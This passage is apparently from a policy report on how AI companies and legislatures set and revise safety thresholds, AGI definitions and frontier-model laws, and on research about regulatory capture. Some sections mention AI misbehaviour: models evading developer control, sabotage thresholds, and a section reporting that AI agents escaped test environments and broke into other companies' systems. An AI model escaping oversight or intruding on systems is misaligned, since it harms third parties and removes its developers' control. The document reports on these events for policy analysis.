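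- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It must then make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained before going ahead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case. It must then match their precautions.

Neither commitment applies if even one rival is close behind with weak safeguards. Anthropic could still pause, and has said it would strongly consider doing so. It made the change on the grounds that a company that pauses alone lets the least careful developers set the pace and loses its own ability to do safety research.

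This argument is persuasive, but every developer can make it. If four companies each have a model that could help a terrorist, each can truthfully say that withdrawing only its own would hardly reduce the danger, even though withdrawing all four would end it. Anthropic also acknowledges that the situation it describes had not yet arisen when it changed the policy.

The older promise was less firm than many readers thought, because Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise it if other developers did not make similar promises. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI policy research group GovAI, concludes that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. GovAI also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

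The companies had already given themselves some discretion. The Decoder reported in 2025 that OpenAI might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided the change did not raise the overall risk. When Google decides whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable, it considers whether similar models with few safeguards are already available.

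### Showing danger and ruling it out

Suppose a company has a model attempt a dangerous task 20 times, and it fails every time. If the company needs safeguards only when tests show the model is dangerous, it can release the model without them. If the company has to rule the danger out, 20 failures are not enough, because a model that succeeds 14 percent of the time would still fail all 20 attempts in about one test out of 20. To rule out a success rate above 1 percent with the same confidence, the company would need about 300 straight failures. The burden of proof differs in the same way between drugs and dietary supplements.

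In October 2024 Anthropic began requiring itself to make an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold, instead of relying on tests it had specified in advance. Under this rule, it launched Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections in May 2025 because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the weapons threshold.

In its public log of policy changes, Anthropic stated on February 10, 2026, that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating entry-level AI research. It admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgments than it would like. Two weeks later, its rewritten policy no longer included that threshold. The current threshold for automated research is much higher, and it counts as met only if Anthropic determines that it is.

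The rewrite kept much of what the old threshold required, though the timing looks bad. The old threshold mainly required Anthropic to explain how it had dealt with the risk that a model would pursue harmful goals of its own. Anthropic is expected to do something similar under a new threshold for misaligned systems, which applies as soon as damaging sabotage is plausible.

Outside reviewers can also ask whether a company has ruled out a danger. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February argument that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. The argument relied partly on a staff survey, which METR criticized for its small sample and its framing. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI would greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR agreed with the conclusion only because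 of other evidence that had appeared since, and would probably have disagreed on Anthropic's evidence alone.

### Changes made close to the line

OpenAI published its second framework on April 15, 2025, the day before it launched its o3 model. The new version dropped the persuasion category, in which earlier models had scored "medium," one level below the "high" rating that would have barred release until safeguards lowered the score. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm and that it planned to rely on its usage rules and monitoring instead.

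Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing. He quotes the old definition of "critical", a model able to persuade almost anyone to act against their own interest, which is hard to call a minor harm. OpenAI may have had a point about lower levels, where the response depends on society as well as on one developer. But five months later Google DeepMind (2025), a rival with similar expertise, judged the danger serious enough to track and added a threshold for harmful manipulation. There is no sign that o3 would have reached "high", so the change is weaker evidence of self-dealing than the one-day gap suggests.

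Anthropic made a smaller change on May 14, 2025, eight days before it launched Opus 4. Its security standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the threats it covered, and the new wording excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the weapons danger came from many people getting access to an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to happen through a trick that defeated the filters than through theft by one of the few employees able to steal the model.

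That is a reasonable account of the threat, but Anthropic offered it just as the standard was about to apply to a real product. Google later did the opposite, adding measures against insider threats to its security standard for misuse risks in April 2026, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent summary.

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is the most consequential case. A model meets it if it can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. Anthropic also counts it as met if AI progress doubles in speed, automation plausibly accounts for much of the doubling, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling means two years' normal progress in one year. If combined gains in computing power and efficiency normally multiply a measure of progress by 9 each year, a doubled pace would multiply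 it by 81.

On July 8, 2026, Anthropic reworded the threshold to clarify whether it covers AI that only offsets a slowdown. If progress would have slowed to half its former pace without AI tools, and AI restores the old pace, then AI has doubled progress compared with what would have happened otherwise, but progress is no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold, because it wanted to detect the start of a runaway process in which AI builds better AI ever faster. A steady pace does suggest that no such process has begun, but the company would still depend on AI for half its progress, which seems a good reason for extra oversight.

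Anthropic's August risk report assessed its models as of July 15, a week later. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR, which saw the private version, calculated that Anthropic's own figures implied 1.97. In the example above, a factor of 1.97 would multiply progress by about 76 instead of 81. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking that the models had not yet crossed the threshold.

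Anthropic then declared that the threshold had been met. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and it became steadily more candid in its filings with the securities regulator.

- On October 26 it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterward.
- On November 2 it added that this had already happened in the past.
- On November 10 it announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had seen in current ones.

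Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Outsiders also can't check the forecasts behind the decision. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could speed up other developers.

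The declaration is evidence against the most cynical reading of the July change, since a company that only wanted to avoid the threshold could have waited or reworded it again. But meeting the threshold now obliges Anthropic to do less than it would have under the 2023 promise. The policy calls for ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of AI development, and tests of whether the models have harmful goals. It also requires an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers a model over the threshold. It requires a pause only if one of the two conditions about competitors applies.

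### "AGI" in the OpenAI and Microsoft contract

A threshold can also determine how two companies divide money. OpenAI's charter describes artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, its license covered only pre-AGI technology, and OpenAI's board would decide when AGI had arrived.

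That left Microsoft exposed to a decision by OpenAI. In December 2024 The Information reported that the companies had agreed in 2023 on a financial definition, under which OpenAI would reach AGI once its systems could generate about $100 billion in profits. This gave Microsoft a more definite test than the opinion of OpenAI's board, but it is a poor proxy for general intelligence, since a narrow product could meet it by being very popular and a brilliant system could miss it because its owner gave it away.

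In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Less depended on the declaration by then, because Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032 even if AGI arrived. But its share of OpenAI's revenue would end once the panel confirmed AGI. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* puts that share at 20 percent. If OpenAI had revenue of $40 billion in a year, the panel's decision would determine which company got $8 billion of it.

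The companies confirmed in February 2026 that the definition and the process were unchanged. Two months later they agreed that the payments would run through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison (2026) and the analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2026) both took this wording to mean that the AGI clause no longer had any effect. OpenAI had not publicly declared AGI, so the panel never had to decide what the term meant.

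### Who certifies a definition

In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, published in June 2026, Aguilera Briones argues that more evidence about what AI can do will not end such disputes, because rival definitions measure different things. The paper sorts definitions of AGI into families and tests them on the claim that today's systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many mental tasks.

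The claim holds only under definitions based on task performance. It fails under definitions based on stages of capability, on psychological tests or on how efficiently a system learns new skills. It can't be judged under economic definitions without evidence that AI is replacing workers, and skeptics who reject the term decline to judge it. The evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, so some of these results may already have changed. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and scored them alone, and acknowledges that others need to repeat the exercise.

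The paper's audit is more useful here. It consists of five questions: who wrote a definition, who has an interest in the result, who certifies it, who checks it from outside and who can revise it. Here are the answers for two of the definitions above.

| | Anthropic's automated-research threshold | AGI clause after October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Anthropic | OpenAI and Microsoft |
| Interest | A "no" spares Anthropic extra duties | OpenAI gains from a "yes", Microsoft from a "no" |
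| Certification | Anthropic | OpenAI declares, the panel confirms |
| Outside check | METR, with limits on what it may publish | The panel |
| Revision | Anthropic's board, after management proposes a change | Both companies together |

The AGI clause looks better in principle because each company had reason to resist a definition that favored the other. But their opposed interests protected the companies rather than the public, since the two could still drop the clause once that suited both. Aguilera Briones wants governments to be able to contest, certify and revise definitions that they now take from industry, and calls this ability "definitional sovereignty". An audit of this kind can reveal a conflict of interest but can't show whether the definition is wrong, and the paper doesn't claim otherwise.

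### Learning or convenience?

Companies had good reasons to revise their first thresholds, which they wrote before anyone had much experience with them. Anthropic's original threshold for self-copying was a placeholder, and the company later concluded that self-copying abilities at that level did not justify the stronger safeguards. Revisions have also covered more dangers and added outside checks. Since April 2026, for example, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of Anthropic's board, has had the power to request an external review of a risk report.

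Some lessons also suited the companies that drew them. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days past its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval between tests to six months, explaining that frequent deadlines had led to rushed work. That explanation is believable, but if progress doubles in speed, as much will change in six months as used to change in a year.

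Mowshowitz no longer takes company thresholds literally. He expects a company to change or ignore a threshold if a model crosses it but seems harmless, and to treat an obviously risky model as if it had crossed one. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly made good release decisions so far. He accepts that companies must sometimes loosen their rules, but wants a much higher bar for changes made in response to a pending event.

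That seems the right standard, because a threshold set in advance is meant to bind a company when it has a product to sell. By that standard, the insider exclusion is the least defensible of the changes described here, though it may have been harmless. The July rewording would be easier to judge if Anthropic had also published its assessment of the same models under the old wording.

### The three-part test without a regulator

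The three-part test does not fit these frameworks well. The third part, that industry caused the shift, is always met here because the company writes the rule. The AGI clause fails the first part because it served two companies and had no stated public purpose.

Anthropic's promise to hold back dangerous models had a public purpose, and making it conditional on what rivals do moved it closer to what a company in a race would want. Whether the change also went against the public interest depends on whether pausing alone would have made the world safer. Anthropic thinks it wouldn't have, and nobody has tested this. Even if Anthropic is wrong, "broken promise" describes the change better than "capture", because no public authority had adopted the rule. This argument weakens once laws require companies to publish and follow these frameworks, because a company that changes its own threshold may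 then also change its legal duties.

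## Thresholds and technical standards in AI law, 2025 and 2026

California, New York and Illinois now require the largest developers of frontier models to publish and follow a framework for handling catastrophic risk. Developers used to write these frameworks voluntarily. The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, and a European committee is writing detailed requirements for high-risk systems. Companies lobbied lawmakers in California and New York as they redrew several of the definitions that determine which developers the state laws cover.

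### Which developers the laws cover

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) | Illinois | EU (AI Act and 2025 guidelines) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over 10^23 FLOP for a general-purpose model; over 10^25 for the upper tier |
| Yearly revenue that brings the main duties | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | No revenue test |
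| Serious harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident | Same | Same | No fixed number; large-scale harm to health, safety, rights or society |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 | August 2025 |

The American definitions are nearly identical because Illinois and New York adopted the wording of the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025). A risk counts as catastrophic only if the model could cause the harm in one of three ways: by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

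In California and New York, a developer above the compute threshold but below $500 million in revenue has lighter duties. It must report serious incidents and publish basic facts about each model it releases, but it does not need a framework. The compute total includes later training as well as the first run. If a developer trains a model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP and then uses another 3 × 10^25 to improve it, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, which exceeds the threshold.

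The EU's lower figure comes from guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025. The guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and generates text, images or video (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining frontier model*). Above 10^25 FLOP, the law presumes that the model poses systemic risk, and the developer has two weeks to notify the Commission. The developer can rebut this presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones.

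The guidelines also deny the Act's open-source exemption to licenses that restrict companies with very large numbers of users, which settled a question raised by Meta's Llama license.

### From bill to law in California

SB 53 succeeded SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for recommendations. Senator Scott Wiener, who had also written SB 1047, based the new bill on those recommendations, and Newsom signed it in September 2025. The table shows how the bill changed over its last two months. The July column includes amendments that an Assembly committee proposed that month.

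| | July 2025 | Law |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue threshold | $100 million | $500 million |
| People harmed in a catastrophe | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Theft of a model's weights | Always reportable | Reportable if somebody dies or is injured |
| Loss of control over a model | Reportable if it causes death, injury or financial damage | Reportable if it causes death or injury |
| Risks from a developer's own use of its models | Developer publishes its assessments | Developer sends the state confidential summaries |
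| Outside audits | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Power to redefine the covered developers | Attorney general | Legislature, with yearly advice from a state department |

A thief who has a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards. The July version would have required the developer to report such a theft to the state while there was still time to act, but under the law as enacted, the developer may not have to report it until somebody has been hurt.

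In its September analysis, *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists most of these changes and explains that they were meant "to address opposition concerns". The lower number of victims, which made the law broader, is not on the list. The committee's July analysis shows that the committee itself proposed the first revenue threshold, $100 million, to avoid overburdening smaller startups.

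The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, which wanted the bill amended, opposed any revenue threshold. They wrote that a law about dangerous models should apply based on the model, not the size of its developer. They cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that a small firm can build a powerful model, and quoted the governor's experts, who had warned against thresholds based on the developer. The groups did not ask for the $500 million threshold in their letter, though it looks like a favor to industry. It mostly helps young companies that spend heavily on training before they have much to sell.

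Anthropic supported SB 53. It told the legislature that the requirements would formalize what it and several competitors already did, and it welcomed the lighter treatment of small companies. The law therefore required little new from Anthropic, although it also stops Anthropic from quietly abandoning those practices later.

The American Prospect reports that OpenAI and other large technology companies helped weaken the bill. It is hard to find out who asked for which change. When the San Francisco Public Press requested records of Wiener's contacts with the industry, Wiener did not respond, and legislative officials declined to release them because California law exempts lawmakers' correspondence from disclosure.

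### New York's law, before and after

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on the condition that legislators rewrite it, and signed the rewritten version on March 27, 2026.

| | As passed in June 2025 | As amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | Over 10^26 FLOP and over $100 million in compute, or a smaller model derived from one for over $5 million | Over 10^26 FLOP |
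| Developer with the main duties | Over $100 million spent on training frontier models | Over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Serious harm | 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion | More than 50 people, or over $1 billion |
| "Deploy" | Includes the developer's own use | Supplying the model to others |
| Unreasonably risky models | Developer may not deploy them | No ban |
| Incident reports | Required on evidence of increased risk | Mostly required after death or injury |
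| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The June column follows the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), and the March column follows the Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) adds that the rewrite removed yearly audits and whistleblower protections. The bill that passed in June contained neither, so Cooley seems to be describing an earlier draft.

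Changing the test from spending to revenue matters most for a company that has raised a lot of money but has few sales. Suppose a startup raises $2 billion, spends $400 million training a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and earns $60 million a year. The June version would have imposed every duty in the law on this startup, while the amended version requires it only to report incidents and publish a short description of the model, even though the model is equally capable in both cases.

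The rewrite also dropped the clause on distillation (training a smaller model on a larger one's output). A person who had seen Hochul's proposal told Lapowsky, in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat*, that this "just let China off the hook", because DeepSeek reportedly trains models this way. The change mattered less than that suggests, because even the June version imposed duties only on developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on frontier models. A company that distilled models for $20 million each would have had to make six before the law applied.

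### Who wanted New York to copy California

Hochul first proposed replacing the whole bill with text almost identical to SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). In her signing memorandum, she objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

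That criticism is fair for a phrase like "unreasonable risk", which a developer could interpret in many ways, but it doesn't explain the new rule on stolen weights. A requirement to "report any theft that shows an increased risk" is only a little vaguer than one to "report a theft that injures someone", and it is far more useful as a warning.

Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) describes some concessions that New York legislators won. Developers in the state have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. Large developers must also register with a new office in the state's financial regulator, which can write further rules.

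By then, the bill's opponents included Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million, backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The fund ran an advertisement against Alex Bores, one of the bill's two sponsors, who was running for Congress. Another group that Andreessen Horowitz supported spent over $100,000 on digital advertisements against the bill. Senator Andrew Gounardes, the bill's other sponsor, told the Public Press that venture capitalists had applied heavy pressure during the negotiations and that Hochul's office had insisted on California's approach.

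On the other side, Bores co-hosted a fundraiser that brought Hochul's campaign about $250,000. A spokesperson for Hochul told Lapowsky that donations had no effect on the governor's decisions. The proposal also went further than the local industry had asked, since Lapowsky's sources said Tech:NYC, the city's technology lobby, preferred some of the bill's wording to California's. Tech:NYC (2025) still welcomed the result because companies would face fewer differences between states.

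### Illinois adds an auditor

Illinois's law, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, goes further than the other two. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Failing to have the audit can cost a developer $1 million the first time and $3 million after that.

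*Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill. OpenAI's representative told a Senate committee that aligned laws in Illinois, California and New York could set a national direction while Congress did nothing. TechNet, one of the trade groups that had wanted changes to SB 53, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards to guide them.

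The audit checks whether a developer has obeyed the law, which mostly means whether it has followed its own framework. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, an advocacy group that helped shape the bill, told Dougherty that a developer could follow its framework fully and still release something dangerous. If the developer materially changes a capability threshold in its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it doesn't need anyone's permission. Anthropic could therefore reword its threshold for automated research again under any of these laws, and an auditor would then check the company against the new wording.

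### The federal bills of 2026

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026) reports that the bill would put its main duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue and license independent organizations to audit them. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* notes that it would also stop states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models.

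On July 23, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) describes three tiers of duties.

- A model trained with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier model. An official in the Commerce Department could change that number by rule.
- Large frontier developers would publish a framework and report safety incidents.
- The very largest would also hire licensed verifiers for continuing assessments.

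The House referred the bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee. Four of its six sponsors sit on Energy and Commerce, which gives it a better start than most bills. It was still in committee when Restrepo wrote in late July.

A federal law that overrode the states would move the decision to another authority, which is one of the four routes a firm can use to improve its position. The rules wouldn't necessarily be weaker, since California and New York require no audits and the federal bills would add an audit requirement for developers there. Illinois would lose the most from a three-year ban on state laws, because its audits begin in 2028 and the ban could cover the first two or three.

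### Do fixed compute lines go out of date?

The most detailed case against a fixed compute threshold comes from the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. The center is a think tank whose parent organization takes money from large technology companies. When the Biden administration first used 10^26 FLOP as a threshold in 2023, no model on the market had reached it. Grok 3 became the first in February 2025. Epoch AI projects that about 30 notable models will exceed the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, though the category was meant for a handful of systems.

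The center also argues that the threshold will miss models it should cover. As training methods improve, developers need less compute to reach the same ability. They can also distill a large model into a small one. Newer reasoning models do much of their computing when they answer a question, and training compute doesn't include that.

These two complaints call for opposite remedies. Suppose the compute needed for a given level of ability halves every year. A model that took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train in 2025 would take 2.5 × 10^25 in 2028 and fall below the threshold in the American laws, although it would be no less dangerous. Legislators would have to lower the threshold to keep covering such a model, but raise it to keep the number of covered models small.

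The right remedy depends on the category's purpose. If a law is meant to monitor the newest and least understood systems, it makes sense for the threshold to rise with the frontier. But all three state laws define their purpose by deaths and damage, and a model that can help someone make a weapon doesn't become safer because 200 others can do the same. The burden of covering too many models is also lower than the projection implies, because the count is of models rather than companies. Rijo cites a June 2025 Epoch count of 33 models above the European threshold, from only 12 developers. The revenue test in the American laws already exempts small firms from the expensive duties.

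The center wants Congress to have a federal agency write and regularly update a definition based on dangerous capabilities, in consultation with the private sector. California's expert group similarly recommended that lawmakers be able to change what a threshold measures as well as its numerical value.

Companies would have a lot of influence over a capability test because they know the most about choosing and running one. A compute threshold leaves them little to dispute. Existing laws differ in how easily officials can change that threshold. The European Commission can amend its threshold through a delegated act, without a new law, while California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature.

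### How a European committee makes a duty testable

Most of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems are general. Article 15, for example, requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which a company cannot test for. The Commission therefore asked two European standards organizations, CEN and CENELEC, to write harmonised standards, and they gave the work to a joint committee, JTC 21. Its experts draft a text, and national standards bodies comment and vote on it. If the Commission then cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that companies following it comply with the matching part of the law. Following the standard is voluntary, but few companies will want to prove compliance another way.

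Suppose a hiring tool wrongly rejects 10 percent of qualified men and 14 percent of qualified women. The tool passes if the committee sets the largest allowed gap at 5 percentage points and fails if it sets it at 2. If 50,000 qualified women apply, the tool wrongly rejects 2,000 more of them than it would at the men's rate. The choice of limit is partly technical, because small samples can produce gaps by chance. But the committee is also deciding, without a vote by elected legislators, how much unequal treatment the law tolerates.

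In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory counted that 55 percent of the committee's 143 members worked for companies or consultancies. The usual reply is that companies employ most of the people who know how to build and test these systems, and can afford to send them to years of unpaid meetings. Both points are true, but campaigners complain about the second because a small charity can't spare anyone for that long. Like the group's counts of lobbying meetings, this count measures access, not whose wording was kept. National bodies also hold the final vote.

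The committee also missed the Commission's original April 2025 deadline for the standards by a wide margin. Companies complained that they would soon have to obey rules that nobody had spelled out, and in July 2025 more than 40 European firms asked for a two-year pause. In November the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that contained much of what they wanted.

- High-risk duties, due in August 2026, would start only after the Commission confirmed that standards or similar guidance were ready. The latest dates would be December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI in regulated products.
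- A provider that decided its own system was exempt under Article 6(3) would no longer have to register it in the EU database.

The case for some delay was good, because a company can't sensibly redesign a product to meet a test that doesn't exist yet. But linking the start date to the standards would let a committee with many industry members postpone the law by working slowly. The latest permitted start dates limit that risk. The change to registration is harder to defend, because it has nothing to do with late standards and the register is how an outsider would discover that a provider had exempted itself.

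### Agents that escape during a test

By late 2026 it was unclear whether the AI Act covered models that were not on sale. OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and broke into other systems. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers believe the Act's research exemption covers such testing. On December 4 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

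Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on an AI system or model before the developer puts it on the market or into service. An evaluation of an unreleased model fits that description well. The exemption makes sense because developers must find out what a model does before they can comply with any requirement.

Two other passages suggest that the exemption does not apply. The weaker one is in Article 2(8), which withholds the exemption from testing in real-world conditions. The Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose, whereas an escape onto another company's servers is an accident. Article 55 gives the Commission a stronger argument. It requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may come from the "development" of those models as well as from their sale and use. If a company already sells the escaped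 model or a closely related one, its duties have begun and the exemption may not help, but the company has the better argument if the model is new and unreleased.

A company that never releases its strongest model could stay in that position indefinitely. Under the Act's introduction, a developer's own model counts as on the market when the developer builds it into a product. There is an exception for models used in purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A model that only sorts the company's own files would fall under the exception. A model that writes most of the code for the company's public products is a much harder case, because those products may depend on it.

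The American laws deal with this more directly. Their duties begin when a developer starts training a frontier model, even if it never releases one. In California and New York, a large developer's framework must cover risks from its own use of the model, including the risk that the model gets around oversight. The developer must also send the state a summary of those risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The public learns much less, because developers have to publish a transparency report only when they deploy a model, and "deploy" means supplying it to someone else.

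Earlier versions of the New York and California bills would have regulated developers' internal use more strictly than the final versions. New York's June version counted a developer's own use of a model as deployment, except for training and testing, so its ban on deploying unreasonably risky models would have applied inside the company. California's July version would have made risk assessments of internal use public.

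The same is true of an escape. Suppose an agent breaks into another firm's computers and causes $5 million of damage but no injuries. California's July version would have required a report because the developer lost control of the agent and this caused a financial loss. The June version of the RAISE Act would have required one if the break-in showed an increased risk of critical harm. Lawmakers removed these broader rules less than a year before they would have been useful. Under the laws that passed, the developer must report the break-in only if the model deceived the developer to get around its controls, in a way that showed materially greater catastrophic risk.

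### Applying the three-part test

California's reporting rule is the strongest candidate for capture among these laws. The legislature wrote in the law that the public interest lies in telling the authorities promptly about ongoing and emerging risks. Waiting for an injury before reporting a theft works against that interest. In its analysis, the committee attributes the change to opponents' concerns, which is better evidence of cause than the European record offers for any change to the AI Act.

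This may still not have been capture. The analysis doesn't identify which opponent wanted the change, and the correspondence that might do so is secret. Legislators also routinely ask for more than they expect to get, so a retreat from a bill's first draft is weaker evidence of a shift than a retreat from an existing rule. If this was capture, it was the weak kind, because California had no reporting duty for these models before SB 53.

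New York's rewrite was larger, and it changed an act that both chambers had already passed. Uniform rules across states are beneficial, and wanting them could explain nearly everything Hochul copied from California. But New York departed from California on deadlines and registration, so uniformity was evidently negotiable. We would learn more from records of why the governor's office gave way on those points and not on stolen weights than from the donations, since Hochul received money from both sides.

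The compute thresholds show no sign of capture. The 10^26 figure stayed the same in every version in both states, and New York's rewrite removed a cost test that could have exempted some models. Two large developers supported the Illinois law, the strictest of these laws, so large developers do not always weaken them. The two may have judged that an audit against their own frameworks would be a small burden.

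It is too early to apply the test to the European standards. The committee seats establish access, and the companies that asked for a pause got a proposal close to what they requested. Whether the standards have moved away from the Act's purpose will depend on numbers like the permitted gap in the hiring example, and on whether the drafts show who proposed those numbers.

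## Research on capture in AI policy, 2024 to 2026

The public record rarely shows which company persuaded a lawmaker to change a definition, so researchers have looked for the AI industry's influence by interviewing policy experts, coding news stories and counting the sources that companies cite to regulators. Their studies show that AI companies have a lot of access and work hard to use it, but none traces a particular rule from a company's request to a harmful result.

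### Seventeen interviews

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024) is based on 17 expert interviews that Wei, Ezell and colleagues held in January and February 2024. The experts were mostly Americans who worked in Congress, universities, think tanks or advocacy groups, and none worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. Wei showed them a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

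| Channel | Interviews | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Telling officials that regulation would cost the US a race with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding university labs that depend on company computers |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding details of a model's training data |
| Status | 7 | Dismissing experts outside the industry as out of date |
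| Media capture | 7 | Paying for sponsored articles |

Agenda-setting matters most for category definitions because it includes deciding how to measure harm. One think-tank executive worried that voluntary commitments, such as Anthropic's scaling policy, would in effect set the agenda for regulation. California and New York soon made such policies compulsory, which supports the prediction but doesn't settle whether the public lost as a result. A former congressional staffer suggested that a large company might welcome such a law because it would formalize what the company already does, so only its competitors would have to spend more.

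Most of the experts feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI rules against their competitors, and one of them thought regulatory barriers hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars.

Most of the experts also did not think that the industry had captured American AI policy. This offers limited reassurance, because there was hardly any American AI law to capture in early 2024. The experts named 14 goals for regulation, so they might not have agreed on what a captured rule would look like. Wei and colleagues chose them partly through referrals, so the counts show what a small, informed group believed, not how often companies used each channel.

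### Counting capture in the news

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms of capture and looked for them in 100 news articles. They found 249 instances, with at least one in 89 of the articles. They want policymakers to treat capture as an emergency.

The total depends heavily on what counts as a mechanism. The list includes lobbying and bribery, but also exaggerating what a technology can do and complaining about unfair rules. It also includes disregarding existing laws, although a company that breaks a copyright law hasn't changed it. Two people read each article separately. Before they discussed their differences, they had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35.

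The choice of articles also affected the results. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the 25 articles from the researchers' own collection, but in only 3 percent of the 75 Reuters articles found through a systematic search. Birhane and colleagues state that they did not try to measure how much capture occurs. Their catalog is a useful guide to what to look for, but its 249 instances are not a count of captured rules.

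### What businesses cite to regulators

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, from November 2026, examines a narrower concern called information capture, in which companies submit so much technical material that they gain control over an agency's decisions. US agencies usually invite written comments from the public when they plan a rule or want advice. The researchers collected comments on 40 AI-related requests and proposals from 10 federal agencies. They removed very short comments and mass-produced letters, which left 2,664 of 13,698.

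A language model then extracted the sources that each comment cited. In a hand-checked sample, it found 81 to 90 percent of them, depending on the type of citation. The researchers compared the groups, adjusting for comment length.

| Commenter | Sources cited in a comment of typical length | Research articles cited, compared with businesses |
|---|---|---|
| University | 9.6 | About 8 times as many |
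| Civil society group | 9.3 | About 3 times as many |
| Government body | 8.6 | About 6 times as many |
| Trade association or coalition | 6.7 | No clear difference |
| Business | 4.0 | – |
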